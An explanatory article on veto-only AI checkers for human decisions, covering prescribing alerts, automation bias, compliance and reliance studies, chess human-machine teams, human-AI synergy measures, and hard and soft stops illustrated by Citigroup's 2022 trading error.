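# AI as a veto-only checker on human decisions in high-stakes work

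## What a veto-only checker is

A veto-only checker is a computer system that examines a decision a person has just made and may object to it, but may not start an action. The most familiar kind is hospital software that compares each drug order with the patient's record and warns the prescriber of a likely mistake. Professional tennis has used a related system since 2006, in which cameras are used to correct officials' line calls, and researchers have modeled another for welfare offices. Older checkers follow rules hand-written by experts, while newer designs use machine learning or a large language model. A veto-only checker is meant to catch slips while leaving a person in charge, but people may work differently once they know that a machine checks them.

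### One prescription, step by step

Suppose a junior doctor admits a patient with a chest infection and orders amoxicillin, a penicillin antibiotic. The checker runs only after the doctor has chosen the drug and dose and submitted the order. It compares the order with the allergies, diagnoses, test results and other medicines in the patient's record. If it finds no conflict, it does nothing, and the doctor goes on to the next order.

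An electronic prescribing system can show an alert when someone prescribes penicillin for a patient whose record lists an allergy to it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated version of such a system for medical students. Its alert window showed a general warning about the type of error, then the details, and a link to a standard drug reference. The student could either remove the medicine or override the alert by giving a reason and prescribe it anyway.

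The doctor in the example might cancel the amoxicillin and choose another antibiotic without any input from the checker. Or the doctor might have learned from the patient that the "allergy" was an upset stomach twenty years ago, and prescribe the amoxicillin anyway. Going ahead despite a warning is called an override, and it can be the right decision.

### Checkers, advisers and actors

This software differs from other decision aids in its input. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a review for Canada's defense research agency, contrasts it with the expert system, which takes a description of the problem and computes a solution. A critiquing system (the older name for a checker, also called a "critic" since 1986) takes the problem and the user's own solution, and returns a critique. It can therefore work with partial knowledge. Software with a list of allergies and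 drug interactions can catch the amoxicillin error even if it contains nothing about how to treat a chest infection.

An adviser makes a recommendation before the human decides, and the human accepts or rejects it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant way of deploying predictive AI alongside experts. According to the paper, its weakness is that the human must tell good advice from bad, which people do poorly. In the hospital example, an adviser would have suggested an antibiotic before the doctor chose one.

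An actor is an AI that decides by itself, with at most a person overseeing it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, covers this arrangement, which is the reverse of a checker because the human holds the veto. The briefing also says that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person is formally in charge. By the same reasoning, a checker becomes an actor if a doctor cancels every order it flags without looking.

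Line calling in tennis is close to the border between a veto and a reversal. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic review" for systems that check human decisions and can block or reverse likely mistakes, and places it between recommendation and full automation. Officials call a ball in or out without seeing the assessment of Hawk-Eye, the camera system. A player can then challenge the call, and if Hawk-Eye contradicts it, Hawk-Eye's verdict replaces the official's. This reversal goes further than a veto, but the two are nearly the same when only two calls are possible, because ruling out "in" means calling the ball "out". The difference is larger when there are more options. If a checker rejects a prescription for amoxicillin, for example, the prescriber can still choose among many other drugs.

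A checker is also limited by what it can read. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a checker for the main US food-assistance program. After a caseworker makes a preliminary decision on benefits, a language model would read the case file and flag possible errors for a reviewer before the agency authorizes payment. It could flag only errors visible in what the applicant had reported. It would miss income the applicant never mentioned, just as a checker in a hospital would miss an allergy nobody recorded.

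### Four degrees of force

Designers can give an objection more or less force:

- A flag is a warning that a decision may be wrong; the person can carry on without doing anything.
- A soft stop is a block that the person can lift, usually by confirming or giving a reason.
- A hard stop is a block that the person who made the decision cannot lift.
- An automatic intervention takes physical control for a moment to prevent harm, then hands it back.

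Under these definitions, the alert that Lyell and colleagues built is a soft stop, because the student had to do something before the order could proceed. Published work uses the terms less strictly. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, a hard stop may let the user proceed after consulting a pharmacist or a specialist. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a hard stop is any alert the prescriber must answer before moving on, and a soft stop is one the prescriber can close without making a decision. Under the definitions above, the first would be a soft stop and the second something close to a flag. Anyone comparing results for "hard stops" from two hospitals first has to find out what the prescriber could still do at each.

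Automatic intervention stretches the idea of a veto, because the machine itself acts. It counts as checking only if it is brief and the human gets control back. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX went beyond that limit. The EDPS briefing describes how it adjusted the aircraft's stabilizer by itself and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots struggled to override it, and it contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

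### Correct flags, false alarms and misses

Whatever its force, each check ends in one of four ways. The table gives them for the amoxicillin order.

| | The order was wrong | The order was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checker objects | Correct flag: the patient is allergic, and the record lists the allergy | False alarm: the record lists an allergy that the patient does not have |
| Checker stays silent | Miss: the patient is allergic, but nobody recorded it | Correct silence: no allergy, and none on record |

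Four quantities summarize many such checks. Sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that the checker flags. Specificity is the share of right decisions that it leaves alone. The base rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong before the check. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends on the other three. When wrong decisions are rare, even a checker with high specificity can produce mostly false alarms, because there are so many more right decisions to flag by mistake.

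Users experience a checker's positive predictive value, which is the share of its flags that are correct. A doctor never sees the software's sensitivity but soon learns whether its warnings are usually worth reading. The food-assistance simulation assumes that 80% of flags point to real errors, but *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites an earlier review that found low positive predictive value in alerts on computerized orders. There, an alert counted as correct only if it was clinically relevant, which is a stricter test than being true. A warning about a real but harmless drug interaction is accurate but still wastes the doctor's time. After many false or unimportant warnings, people pay less attention to all of them, which is known as alert fatigue.

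These figures describe the checker alone. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue for a separate count for the human and the computer together, because the person can dismiss a correct flag or respond to a false alarm by making a real mistake. The two counts are linked by the heeding rate, which is the share of correct flags after which the human changes the decision. If users click through every warning, the checker prevents no errors, even if it catches all of them.

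### Automation bias

People can also give a checker's output, or its silence, more weight than the available evidence justifies. This is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The report notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

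Relying on an automated aid can produce two kinds of error. Skitka describes them in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, using terms that later researchers adopted. In an omission error, people fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow an automated directive or warning without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concludes that imperfect decision aids lead to both.

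People miss some errors anyway, so a missed error is evidence of automation bias only if people miss more with the aid than without it. Lyell and colleagues found that students overlooked more prescribing errors when the checker failed to warn them than when they had no checker.

### Compliance and reliance

Human-factors researchers distinguish two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on a warning, as when a pilot responds to a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburetor, which can make an engine fail. Reliance is not taking precautions while there is no warning, as when the pilot stops looking for signs of ice because the light is off. An experiment with students, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, pointed to the distinction, and Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, made it central to an analysis of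 how people should respond to warnings. According to Alberdi and colleagues, undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors.

In Meyer's analysis, how much a user trusts a system's warnings should be independent of how much they trust its silence. Trust in warnings should depend on positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, and trust in silence on negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. Knowing that a system often misses problems is therefore no reason to doubt its warnings.

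Real users only partly separate compliance from reliance. Dixon and Wickens had pilots fly a simulated drone while an alarm monitored its gauges. More misses lowered only reliance, but more false alarms seemed to lower both, though the data were too weak to settle it. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley therefore ran a more sensitive test, reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). Thirty-two students kept a joystick-controlled marker on a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 real failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. A fourth group's alarm missed 32 of the 40 failures.

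The misses did not affect compliance. Students responded to the miss-prone alarm in 0.37 seconds on average, against 0.41 with the perfect alarm. With the alarm prone to false alarms, they took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure. This group also tracked the target worse than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent, which Dixon and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were checking the gauge themselves. Each group had only eight students, and everyone knew in advance which way their alarm tended to err.

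Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found the same lopsided pattern with cues that erred in both directions. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, and before each image they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". Their compliance with red cues was the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time, but their reliance on green cues depended on how accurate the red ones were. When only 75% of red cues were right, students gave the green ones no weight, although 90% of those were correct.

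False alarms, then, seem to make people doubt both a system's warnings and its silence. For a checker, doubt about the silence has a benefit, since a doctor who does not trust it keeps checking, which takes time but protects against omission errors. It is less certain how strongly these findings apply to checkers, because the cue in these experiments came before or during the person's judgment. A prescriber who receives an objection has already committed to an order and may defend it.

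### What the veto should change

A veto-only checker can object to a doctor's choice of drug but cannot propose another. Unlike an adviser, it cannot suggest a wrong drug that the doctor would never have thought of, so it should cause fewer commission errors than an adviser of the same accuracy. This advantage should be largest when there are many alternatives and smallest in yes-or-no decisions, where objecting to one answer amounts to recommending the other.

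Even with a veto-only checker, people may still make one kind of commission error, which is abandoning a right decision after a false alarm. Lyell and colleagues defined commission errors as leaving out a safe medicine because of a false alert, and the students in their study often did so. Omission errors also remain possible, and a checker may even encourage them because it is silent most of the time.

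A checker's silence can also lead someone to abandon a correct decision. Breast-screening clinics have used software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for the clinician who decides whether to recall a woman for further tests. The designers meant the marks only as alerts. Under the procedure that Alberdi and colleagues studied, clinicians who had already decided on a recall were not to drop it after seeing the marks, so that nobody would treat a missing mark as evidence of health. A clinician who breaks that rule can at least recognize the violation. Alberdi and colleagues also suspect a less visible effect, in which a clinician who would have recalled a borderline case when working alone waits to see the marks first and, without one, asks for stronger signs of cancer before acting.

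## Whether to let the AI check, advise or act

Chess is useful for comparing an AI that checks human decisions with one that advises or acts, because players have divided decisions with machines in many ways and every game has a clear result.

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played the Bulgarian Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each player could consult a computer running chess software of his choice. Kasparov called the format "advanced chess". The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) attributed the difference to the software, which showed the consequences of each move a player was considering. Neither man had to worry about tactical blunders, which are moves that lose pieces or the game because the player overlooked a reply, so Kasparov lost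 the advantage he had as the better calculator.

On this account the software worked largely as a checker, with the player thinking of a move and the machine showing what was wrong with it. But it could also propose moves, and both players could consult a database of several million games, so the match does not isolate the effect of checking. The comparison also rests on only ten games. Suppose, for simplicity, that every game had a winner, so that Kasparov won seven of the ten. Even if the computers made no difference, there was a one-in-six chance that the four games without them would all be among his seven wins.

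In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" chess tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Strong players with ordinary laptops did better than Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, and Garry Kasparov credits their skill at directing the machines. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) report in *Modeling the Centaur* that human-machine teams, or centaurs, consistently took first place in eight such tournaments between 2005 and 2008, when the best programs were already stronger than any human. The human in a centaur makes the final decision, so the machine is an adviser and the human is, if anything, the checker. The tournaments show that centaurs could beat the programs of the time, but not which part of the human's work helped them win.

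### Whether people still add anything to chess engines

Engines have become much stronger since then. The best evidence on what people add today comes from correspondence chess, a slow form of the game in which players may use engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In the next final, played from 2022 to 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws, and the other ten were wins only because one player had died (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten finalists shared the title.

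The result of that final shows that no finalist's judgment was good enough to win a single game against another finalist with similar software. But no engine entered alone, so the result does not prove that the humans contributed nothing. Edwards thinks people may still have an edge in slow maneuvering where the pawns are locked in place, but the example game was a draw.

Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulations to study why the human contribution shrinks. They paired an engine with a program trained to play like a strong amateur, and a manager program chose between them when they disagreed about a move. When the partners were about equally strong, the better one alone averaged 0.40 points per game against a fixed opponent (a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5). The team averaged 0.48 to 0.50 with a strong engine as manager, and 0.54 with a manager trained only on the results of the team's games.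 These gains disappeared as the engine partner grew stronger.

However, an "oracle" manager that could simulate the opponent's replies found gains even in very unequal teams. No real manager could have that information, but the result shows that the weaker partner was sometimes right and that the difficulty lay in recognizing when. A doctor who receives an objection from a more accurate checker likewise has to recognize when their own judgment is right.

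Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) write in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that when a machine is far better than people at a particular decision, a person who intervenes has few chances to improve the machine's choice and many to spoil it. They add that people may still be useful at other levels, such as setting goals, choosing tools and handling exceptions.

Chess is an unfavorable test for people in one respect, because both sides see the whole board and the human player has no private information. A doctor, by contrast, may know something that isn't in the record.

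### A few well-timed interventions

An AI with limited authority may have a large effect if it uses that authority at the right moments. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured this in a study of cheating at chess. Both players were copies of the engine Stockfish, weakened to a rating of 1500, the level of a person somewhat past the beginner stage. A full-strength Stockfish could replace a few of White's moves with its own. Without help, White scored 0.515 on average. The table gives White's average score with help, over a million games for each figure.

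| Moves the helper could replace | Chosen at random | Chosen when the gain passed a fixed threshold | Chosen by comparing the gain with waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |

A single intervention at a random move did not raise the score. Five random interventions raised it only to 0.585, well below the score from one intervention at a well-chosen move.

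The most effective rule weighs intervening now against saving the intervention for later. Before each of White's moves, the helper estimates how much its own move would raise White's expected final score if the two weak players then carried on alone. It also uses 100,000 stored games to estimate the largest gain it could expect if it waited. It intervenes only if the gain now is at least as large as the expected gain from waiting, plus a margin that Keren set by trial. Leaving the margin aside, if intervening now would add 0.10 to White's expected score and the expected gain from waiting is 0.15, the helper waits. Later in the game, when the expected gain from waiting is only 0.05, a gain of 0.10 is enough.

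No human played in these experiments. Keren compared the weakened engine with people of the same rating on the website Lichess and found that the people were worse at turning an advantage into a win. Allowing for that, Keren estimates by extrapolation that a human with one well-timed intervention would score about 0.63, which would still be a large gain from one move.

The rule also depends on a good estimate of how bad each mistake would be. Chess engines can estimate this well because they can play out a position thousands of times. A hospital checker can usually detect that an order breaks a rule, but its estimate of the harm is much rougher.

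### A good move for the person who has to continue

Keren's helper supplied the strongest move it could find, which may be the wrong move to give a human player. A strong engine chooses a move assuming that equally strong moves will follow, and a weaker player may not find them. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) also reports that the sequences engines recommend are often too demanding for most players.

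In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues tested an alternative. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online chess games to predict how players of a given rating move and how their games end. The model then recommended the move with the best expected result if a player of that rating continued the game. In simulations with one intervention per game, its recommendations beat Stockfish's by more than two percentage points for weak players (rated 800) and about 0.3 points for very strong ones (rated 2400).

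They then recruited 20 players through chess clubs, who played 600 games between them. Each game began just after an ordinary human move, Stockfish's move or the new model's move. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the model's move than after the others. In the weakest group, the gap between the model's move and Stockfish's was more than 35 percentage points. The strongest players did equally well after the model's move and Stockfish's.

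These gaps are much larger than a player would see in ordinary games, because Narayanan and colleagues selected positions where they expected the model's move to be at least 20% better than the alternatives. The move was also already on the board, so the players could not refuse it. The experiment therefore measures how good the advice was if followed, but not whether people would follow it. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) found that tournament players ignored too much of the advice other people gave them about chess positions.

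An AI adviser needs a model of the user as well as of the problem. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) makes this an explicit goal for chess programs by requiring that a weaker partner be able to take over at any point. A veto-only checker may partly avoid this need, because after a veto the person chooses the alternative and will probably choose one they understand.

### What chess cannot say about a bare veto

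Keren supplied players with a move, as did Narayanan and colleagues. A veto only rules out the player's choice, so its value depends on what the player does next. If the player was about to leave a queen undefended, a veto may be nearly as good as a supplied move, because the player will see the threat on a second look. But if only one obscure move saves the game, the player may use up time replacing one losing move with another.

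There appears to be no published test of chess warnings that flag a blunder without suggesting a move, so it is unknown how much of the gain in Keren's experiment would remain if the helper could only object. Part of the software for such a test exists. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) built a neural network that predicts whether a person will make a large mistake on the next move, which a designer could use to time warnings. They tested how well it predicted mistakes, but not whether warnings prevented them. The test would be easy to run. The same players could play some games with no help, some with supplied moves and some with warnings alone.

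### Ruling options out in advance

An experiment outside chess tested something closer to a veto. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built a system that removes some of a person's options and lets them choose among the rest. Their 1,600 participants played a wildfire-fighting game on a map of 100 tiles. At each step the player chose one burning tile to extinguish, while the fire spread at random to neighboring tiles.

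An AI trained on the game scored every burning tile, and the system grayed out those that scored too far below the best one, so the player could not select them. A setting from 0 to 1 controlled how far below the best score an available tile could be. At 1, the player could select any burning tile, and at 0, apart from a small random element, only the highest-scoring one.

Participants did best with the setting near 0.1, scoring 29.65% better than people playing without the system and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The gain over the AI is more surprising, since the AI alone far outscored the unaided players. People evidently chose well among options the AI rated as nearly equal.

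At that setting, though, the AI held most of the authority. The human could settle close calls but could not overrule the AI when it was badly wrong. The result also comes from one simple game, and the researchers had to try many settings to find the one that worked. They say that a version for high-stakes work would have to account for safety and fairness.

This system also differs from a checker because it removes options before the person chooses. Nobody has to abandon a decision they have already made, which may make the restriction easier to accept, but the person never reveals what they would have chosen freely. A checker that waits for the decision leaves a record of each disagreement, which an organization can later use to find out whether the person or the AI was right.

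Designers can divide a choice in other ways. An experiment in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) used "hand-and-brain" chess, in which one partner names a type of piece and the other decides where to move it. When the AI names the piece, it rules out most legal moves without choosing one.

### When a veto amounts to a decision

When there are only two options, a binding veto of one selects the other, as in tennis line calling. If software blocks a doctor's order to send a patient home and nobody can lift the block, the patient stays in the hospital.

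With more options, one veto leaves a real choice, but a series of them may not. Suppose ten drugs are available and the checker objects to all but one. The doctor will end up prescribing that drug after at most nine vetoes. It may take far fewer, because people tend to try options in a predictable order. If nearly every doctor who can't prescribe the first drug turns to the second, a single veto is enough to steer them to the second. A checker trained to object whenever another option has a better predicted outcome will steer decisions in the same way, even if nobody intends it to.

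Much therefore depends on the checker's standard for objecting. It could object only when an order is unsafe, for example because the patient is allergic to the drug. The AI's preferences then don't affect which orders are forbidden, and a doctor who is vetoed three times in a row has proposed three unsafe orders. The checker could instead object whenever a better order exists. Every veto is then also advice, and the checker gradually becomes an actor as the designers make it stricter. This shift is visible in the wildfire game, where the setting runs continuously from full human choice to none.

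Before launch, an organization can test whether the checker leaves people a choice by running every reasonable option for a sample of past decisions through it and counting how many survive. If usually only one does, the checker is in effect making the decision, and the organization should judge it by the standards for an AI that acts. The organization can also limit the number of vetoes on one decision and send the case to a colleague when the limit is reached. These precautions matter less if the person can override a veto.

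### AI alone and AI with people

Whether a person should stay in charge depends partly on whether people and AI together do better than the AI alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi separate two measures that are easy to confuse. Let P stand for performance, H for the human and A for the AI:

- Augmentation is P(H + A) − P(H), the improvement over the human alone.
- Synergy is P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}, the improvement over whichever of the two is better alone.

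A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarized by Ciancarini and Pareschi, found that in earlier experiments people did better on average with AI than without it, but the combination did not outperform the better of the two working alone. A hospital could therefore introduce an AI, see its doctors improve and still get worse results than the AI would have achieved alone. Of the 84 chess studies since 2023 that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped, only seven measured synergy, so chess research has done little to update the meta-analysis's result.

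The wildfire game is a recent case of synergy. Berger and colleagues made a broader comparison, reanalyzing more than 41,000 decisions from ten data sets. Some participants were experts, such as dermatologists judging skin lesions and doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies. Others were members of the public judging whether videos were fake or whether an offender would be rearrested. Every task had two possible answers, so an AI answer that differed from the person's implied that the person was wrong. In the fake-video and rearrest studies, people answered before seeing the AI's answer, as they would with a checker.

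On average, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and was wrong in 13%. In these disagreements, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. The net gain from showing people the AI's answer was therefore about 0.34 × 21 − 0.20 × 13, or 4.5 percentage points.

Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which the person and the AI answer separately. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This resembles a checker whose flags go to a colleague instead of back to the person who made the decision. The second person chose the right answer 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. The next table shows how often each way of settling a disagreement gives the right answer, calculated from these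 averages.

| Who settles the disagreement | Cases settled correctly, as a share of all cases |
| --- | --- |
| The first person, without seeing the AI's answer | 13% |
| The first person, after seeing the AI's answer | about 17.5% |
| A second person, without seeing the AI's answer | about 21% |
| The AI | 21% |

Sending disagreements to a colleague was about as accurate as letting the AI decide everything. Showing the AI's answer to the first person was about 3.5 points less accurate. The second opinions came from pairing answers that people had already given in other studies, so a live trial might turn out differently.

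These averages combine tasks with very different results. When judging whether book reviews were positive, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 51% accurate, barely better than guessing, and the AI 87%. Berger and colleagues' formula for the accuracy of the second-person procedure assumes that people and AI make mistakes independently. It predicts 95% accuracy for the book reviews, better than either alone, but only 69% for the hotel reviews, 18 points below the AI alone.

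Rearranging the formula gives a rule of thumb. If each person is right with probability p, the procedure beats the AI alone as long as the AI's accuracy is below

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

For people who are right 80% of the time, the limit is 94%, so a second human opinion could be worth having even when the AI is considerably better than either person. The real limit is lower because mistakes are not independent. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when it was wrong. Cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too.

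### Choosing between the three roles

Besides accuracy, the choice depends on what the person knows that the AI does not. Straitouri and colleagues give the example of a doctor's conversations with patients, which contain important information that is hard to put into numbers. If such information often changes the right answer, an AI that acts will make mistakes it cannot detect, and one that advises will recommend the wrong thing as confidently as usual. A checker is safer here, provided that it objects only to errors it can identify from the record and that the person can explain why the record is wrong.

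Checking works less well when the main danger is that nobody does anything. If a patient has a dangerous infection and no doctor orders an antibiotic, there is no order to veto. An AI that advises could suggest treatment, and one that acts could start it. A checker helps only if the hospital turns inaction into a decision, for example by requiring the doctor to record that the patient needs no antibiotic.

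The opposite holds when a wrong action is much worse than a delay, as with a tenfold overdose. Blocking the order then prevents the harm, and the doctor can correct the dose a minute later. But a veto can also be risky, because if the checker wrongly blocks an urgent drug, the patient goes without it until somebody resolves the dispute.

The choice also depends on whether the person can find a good alternative after the AI objects. A specialist who has mistyped a dose needs only to know that something is wrong, but a trainee facing an unfamiliar disease may need a suggestion. Narayanan and colleagues' results imply that the suggestion should be one the trainee can carry out.

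Using AI only to check decisions makes the most sense when people are about as accurate as the AI or better, have information it lacks, and can easily correct their mistakes. Letting the AI act makes the most sense when it is much more accurate, has all the relevant information and must respond quickly. Advice suits cases in between, where the person has useful knowledge but may not think of the right option. One hospital may need all three, because the best role for the AI can differ between checking a dose and reading a scan.

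### Withholding action from a more accurate AI

A serious argument against limiting an AI to checking is that more people could die if doctors make more harmful mistakes with its help than it would make alone. Suppose the difference is 3.5 percentage points, as in the averages above. Over 100,000 decisions, the doctors would make 3,500 more mistakes, and if one in a hundred is fatal, 35 more people would die. On this view, having a human make the decision doesn't excuse those deaths, and the people who limit the AI to a veto have to justify the limit.

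One reply is that accuracy on test cases may not carry over to a hospital. Test cases usually contain only information the AI can read, so they leave out the situations where a doctor's additional knowledge matters most. For the same reason, the fake-review figures are weak evidence about medicine. This reply is strong until someone compares the AI with doctors in real use.

Another reply is that an AI could make fewer errors than doctors and still do more harm, because its errors could be worse. It could also repeat one error in every hospital that uses it, whereas doctors' mistakes are more varied and so less likely to do widespread damage. These are reasons to weigh errors by severity and to introduce an AI gradually, but they would not justify permanently restricting a system that still does less harm once severity is counted.

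Defenders of human control also appeal to accountability. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert can bear legal and ethical responsibility and an algorithm cannot, and that European law requires human oversight of high-stakes systems. But oversight need not mean that a person decides every case, and a hospital or manufacturer can be liable for what a machine does. If accountability matters mainly because it makes care safer, it is a weak reason to prefer the arrangement in which more patients die. People who value accountability for its own sake have to say how many additional deaths they would accept to preserve it.

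A more practical reply is that an organization that starts with a checker can record each disagreement, find out who was right and give the AI more authority where its record justifies it. This is harder if the AI acts from the start, because doctors no longer make decisions to compare with the AI's. They may also lose the skill to take over if it fails. This supports checking as a first stage, provided the organization states what result would end it. Otherwise, it could keep the AI as a checker indefinitely while evidence for letting it act accumulates.

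Keeping humans in control also doesn't always require giving up accuracy. In Berger and colleagues' data, sending disagreements to a second person matched the AI's average accuracy while a human approved every final decision. This required a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A hospital with enough specialists might be able to provide that. Where there are too few doctors to give even a first opinion, the argument for letting a more accurate AI act is much harder to rebut.

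## How strongly the checker may intervene

An organization that limits its AI to checking still has to decide how hard it should be for a person to override an objection. Making it harder stops more errors, but also blocks more correct decisions when the checker is wrong. A single system can make some objections harder to override than others, as Citigroup's trading software did on May 2, 2022.

### A $444 billion typing error

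A trader at the bank's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the order screen's field for the number of units of a share index, instead of the field for the value of the basket. At about $7,700 a unit, this created orders worth $444 billion in 349 stocks. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later fined the firm a total of about £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the morning almost minute by minute.

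The trader checked the order in a field that multiplies units by price. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were hard stops and the rest were soft stops. The pop-up had buttons to cancel everything or to override the soft warnings, and the trader clicked override without scrolling down. The hard stops still cancelled 58 orders. A last window gave the correct total for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked OK.

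| Control | Orders stopped | Value stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard stops in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Soft stops in the order system | 0 | $0 |
| Checks on entry to the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions once selling began | 242 | $163 billion |

Nothing blocked the last 42 orders, worth $24.6 billion. The trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed something odd on a separate risk screen and cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% in the first five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

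### Flags

A flag leaves the decision standing unless somebody acts, so a false one takes little more than a glance to dismiss, but a correct one may achieve nothing. Within six seconds, Citigroup's trading system raised 284 flags, one for each order above $25 million. They appeared on the screen of a monitoring desk whose staff were on leave. The team covering for them normally watched clients' orders, and it passed none of the flags on. As the market fell, it phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause. Software at another monitoring team filtered out 226 of the 234 notices about suspended orders, and that team sent its email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

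Flags suit checks that are often wrong or that concern minor harms. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Brian Strom, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, says that very few of the millions of adverse drug interactions have proven clinically important. A hospital that blocked every interacting pair of drugs would mostly block reasonable orders. Flags also work when there is time to reverse the decision, if someone is assigned to read them. The next section covers how many flags a person can usefully read.

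### Soft stops

A soft stop is enough to catch many slips, such as a mistyped dose, because it makes the doctor look again. If the stop is wrong, the doctor loses a few seconds and the patient still gets the drug.

Citigroup's soft stops failed partly because a single click overrode all 646 of them. The warning about the whole basket, which had a soft limit of $100 million, should have been the most useful, but because of the missing data it showed only that the total "cannot be found". Both regulators criticized this design, and the PRA noted that traders could easily click through the pop-ups.

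Even a clearer display might not have been enough. The last window showed the total, $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader still confirmed it. A soft stop is harder to pass by reflex if people have to read it before they can lift it. The software could, for example, have asked the trader to type in the order's total value. That would be tolerable for a warning that appears once a month but not for one that appears with every trade.

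Medical studies give some idea of when a soft stop is enough. Powers and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 articles on hard stops in electronic health records. Four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones, and hard stops did better in three, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. The fourth study found no difference between the two when they prompted staff to renew orders for restraining patients, probably because people who have forgotten something need only a reminder. A hard stop matters more when people know what they are ordering and want it anyway. For instance, a hard stop on unnecessary duplicate laboratory tests saved significantly more money than a soft stop.

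Soft stops are the natural choice when the person can tell whether the objection is correct and may have information that the checker lacks, as when a doctor has learned that a patient's penicillin "allergy" was an upset stomach.

### Hard stops

A hard stop also works on people who are confident and wrong, or who are not reading. But when the checker is mistaken, the stop blocks someone who has a good reason to go ahead, and the harm depends on how long they take to get past it.

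The best evidence on both effects comes from a randomized trial that Strom and colleagues began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006, described in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011). Patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The usual practice was for a pharmacist to telephone anyone who prescribed the two together. The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, either to this practice or to a new alert that blocked the second drug.

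Strom and colleagues called the alert a "nearly" hard stop. As with a hard stop, clinicians had to call the pharmacist to get past it, unless they stated that the antibiotic was for preventing one particular kind of pneumonia, which let them lift the alert themselves. Clinicians used this exception only seven times.

The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the other group when the alert would have appeared. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

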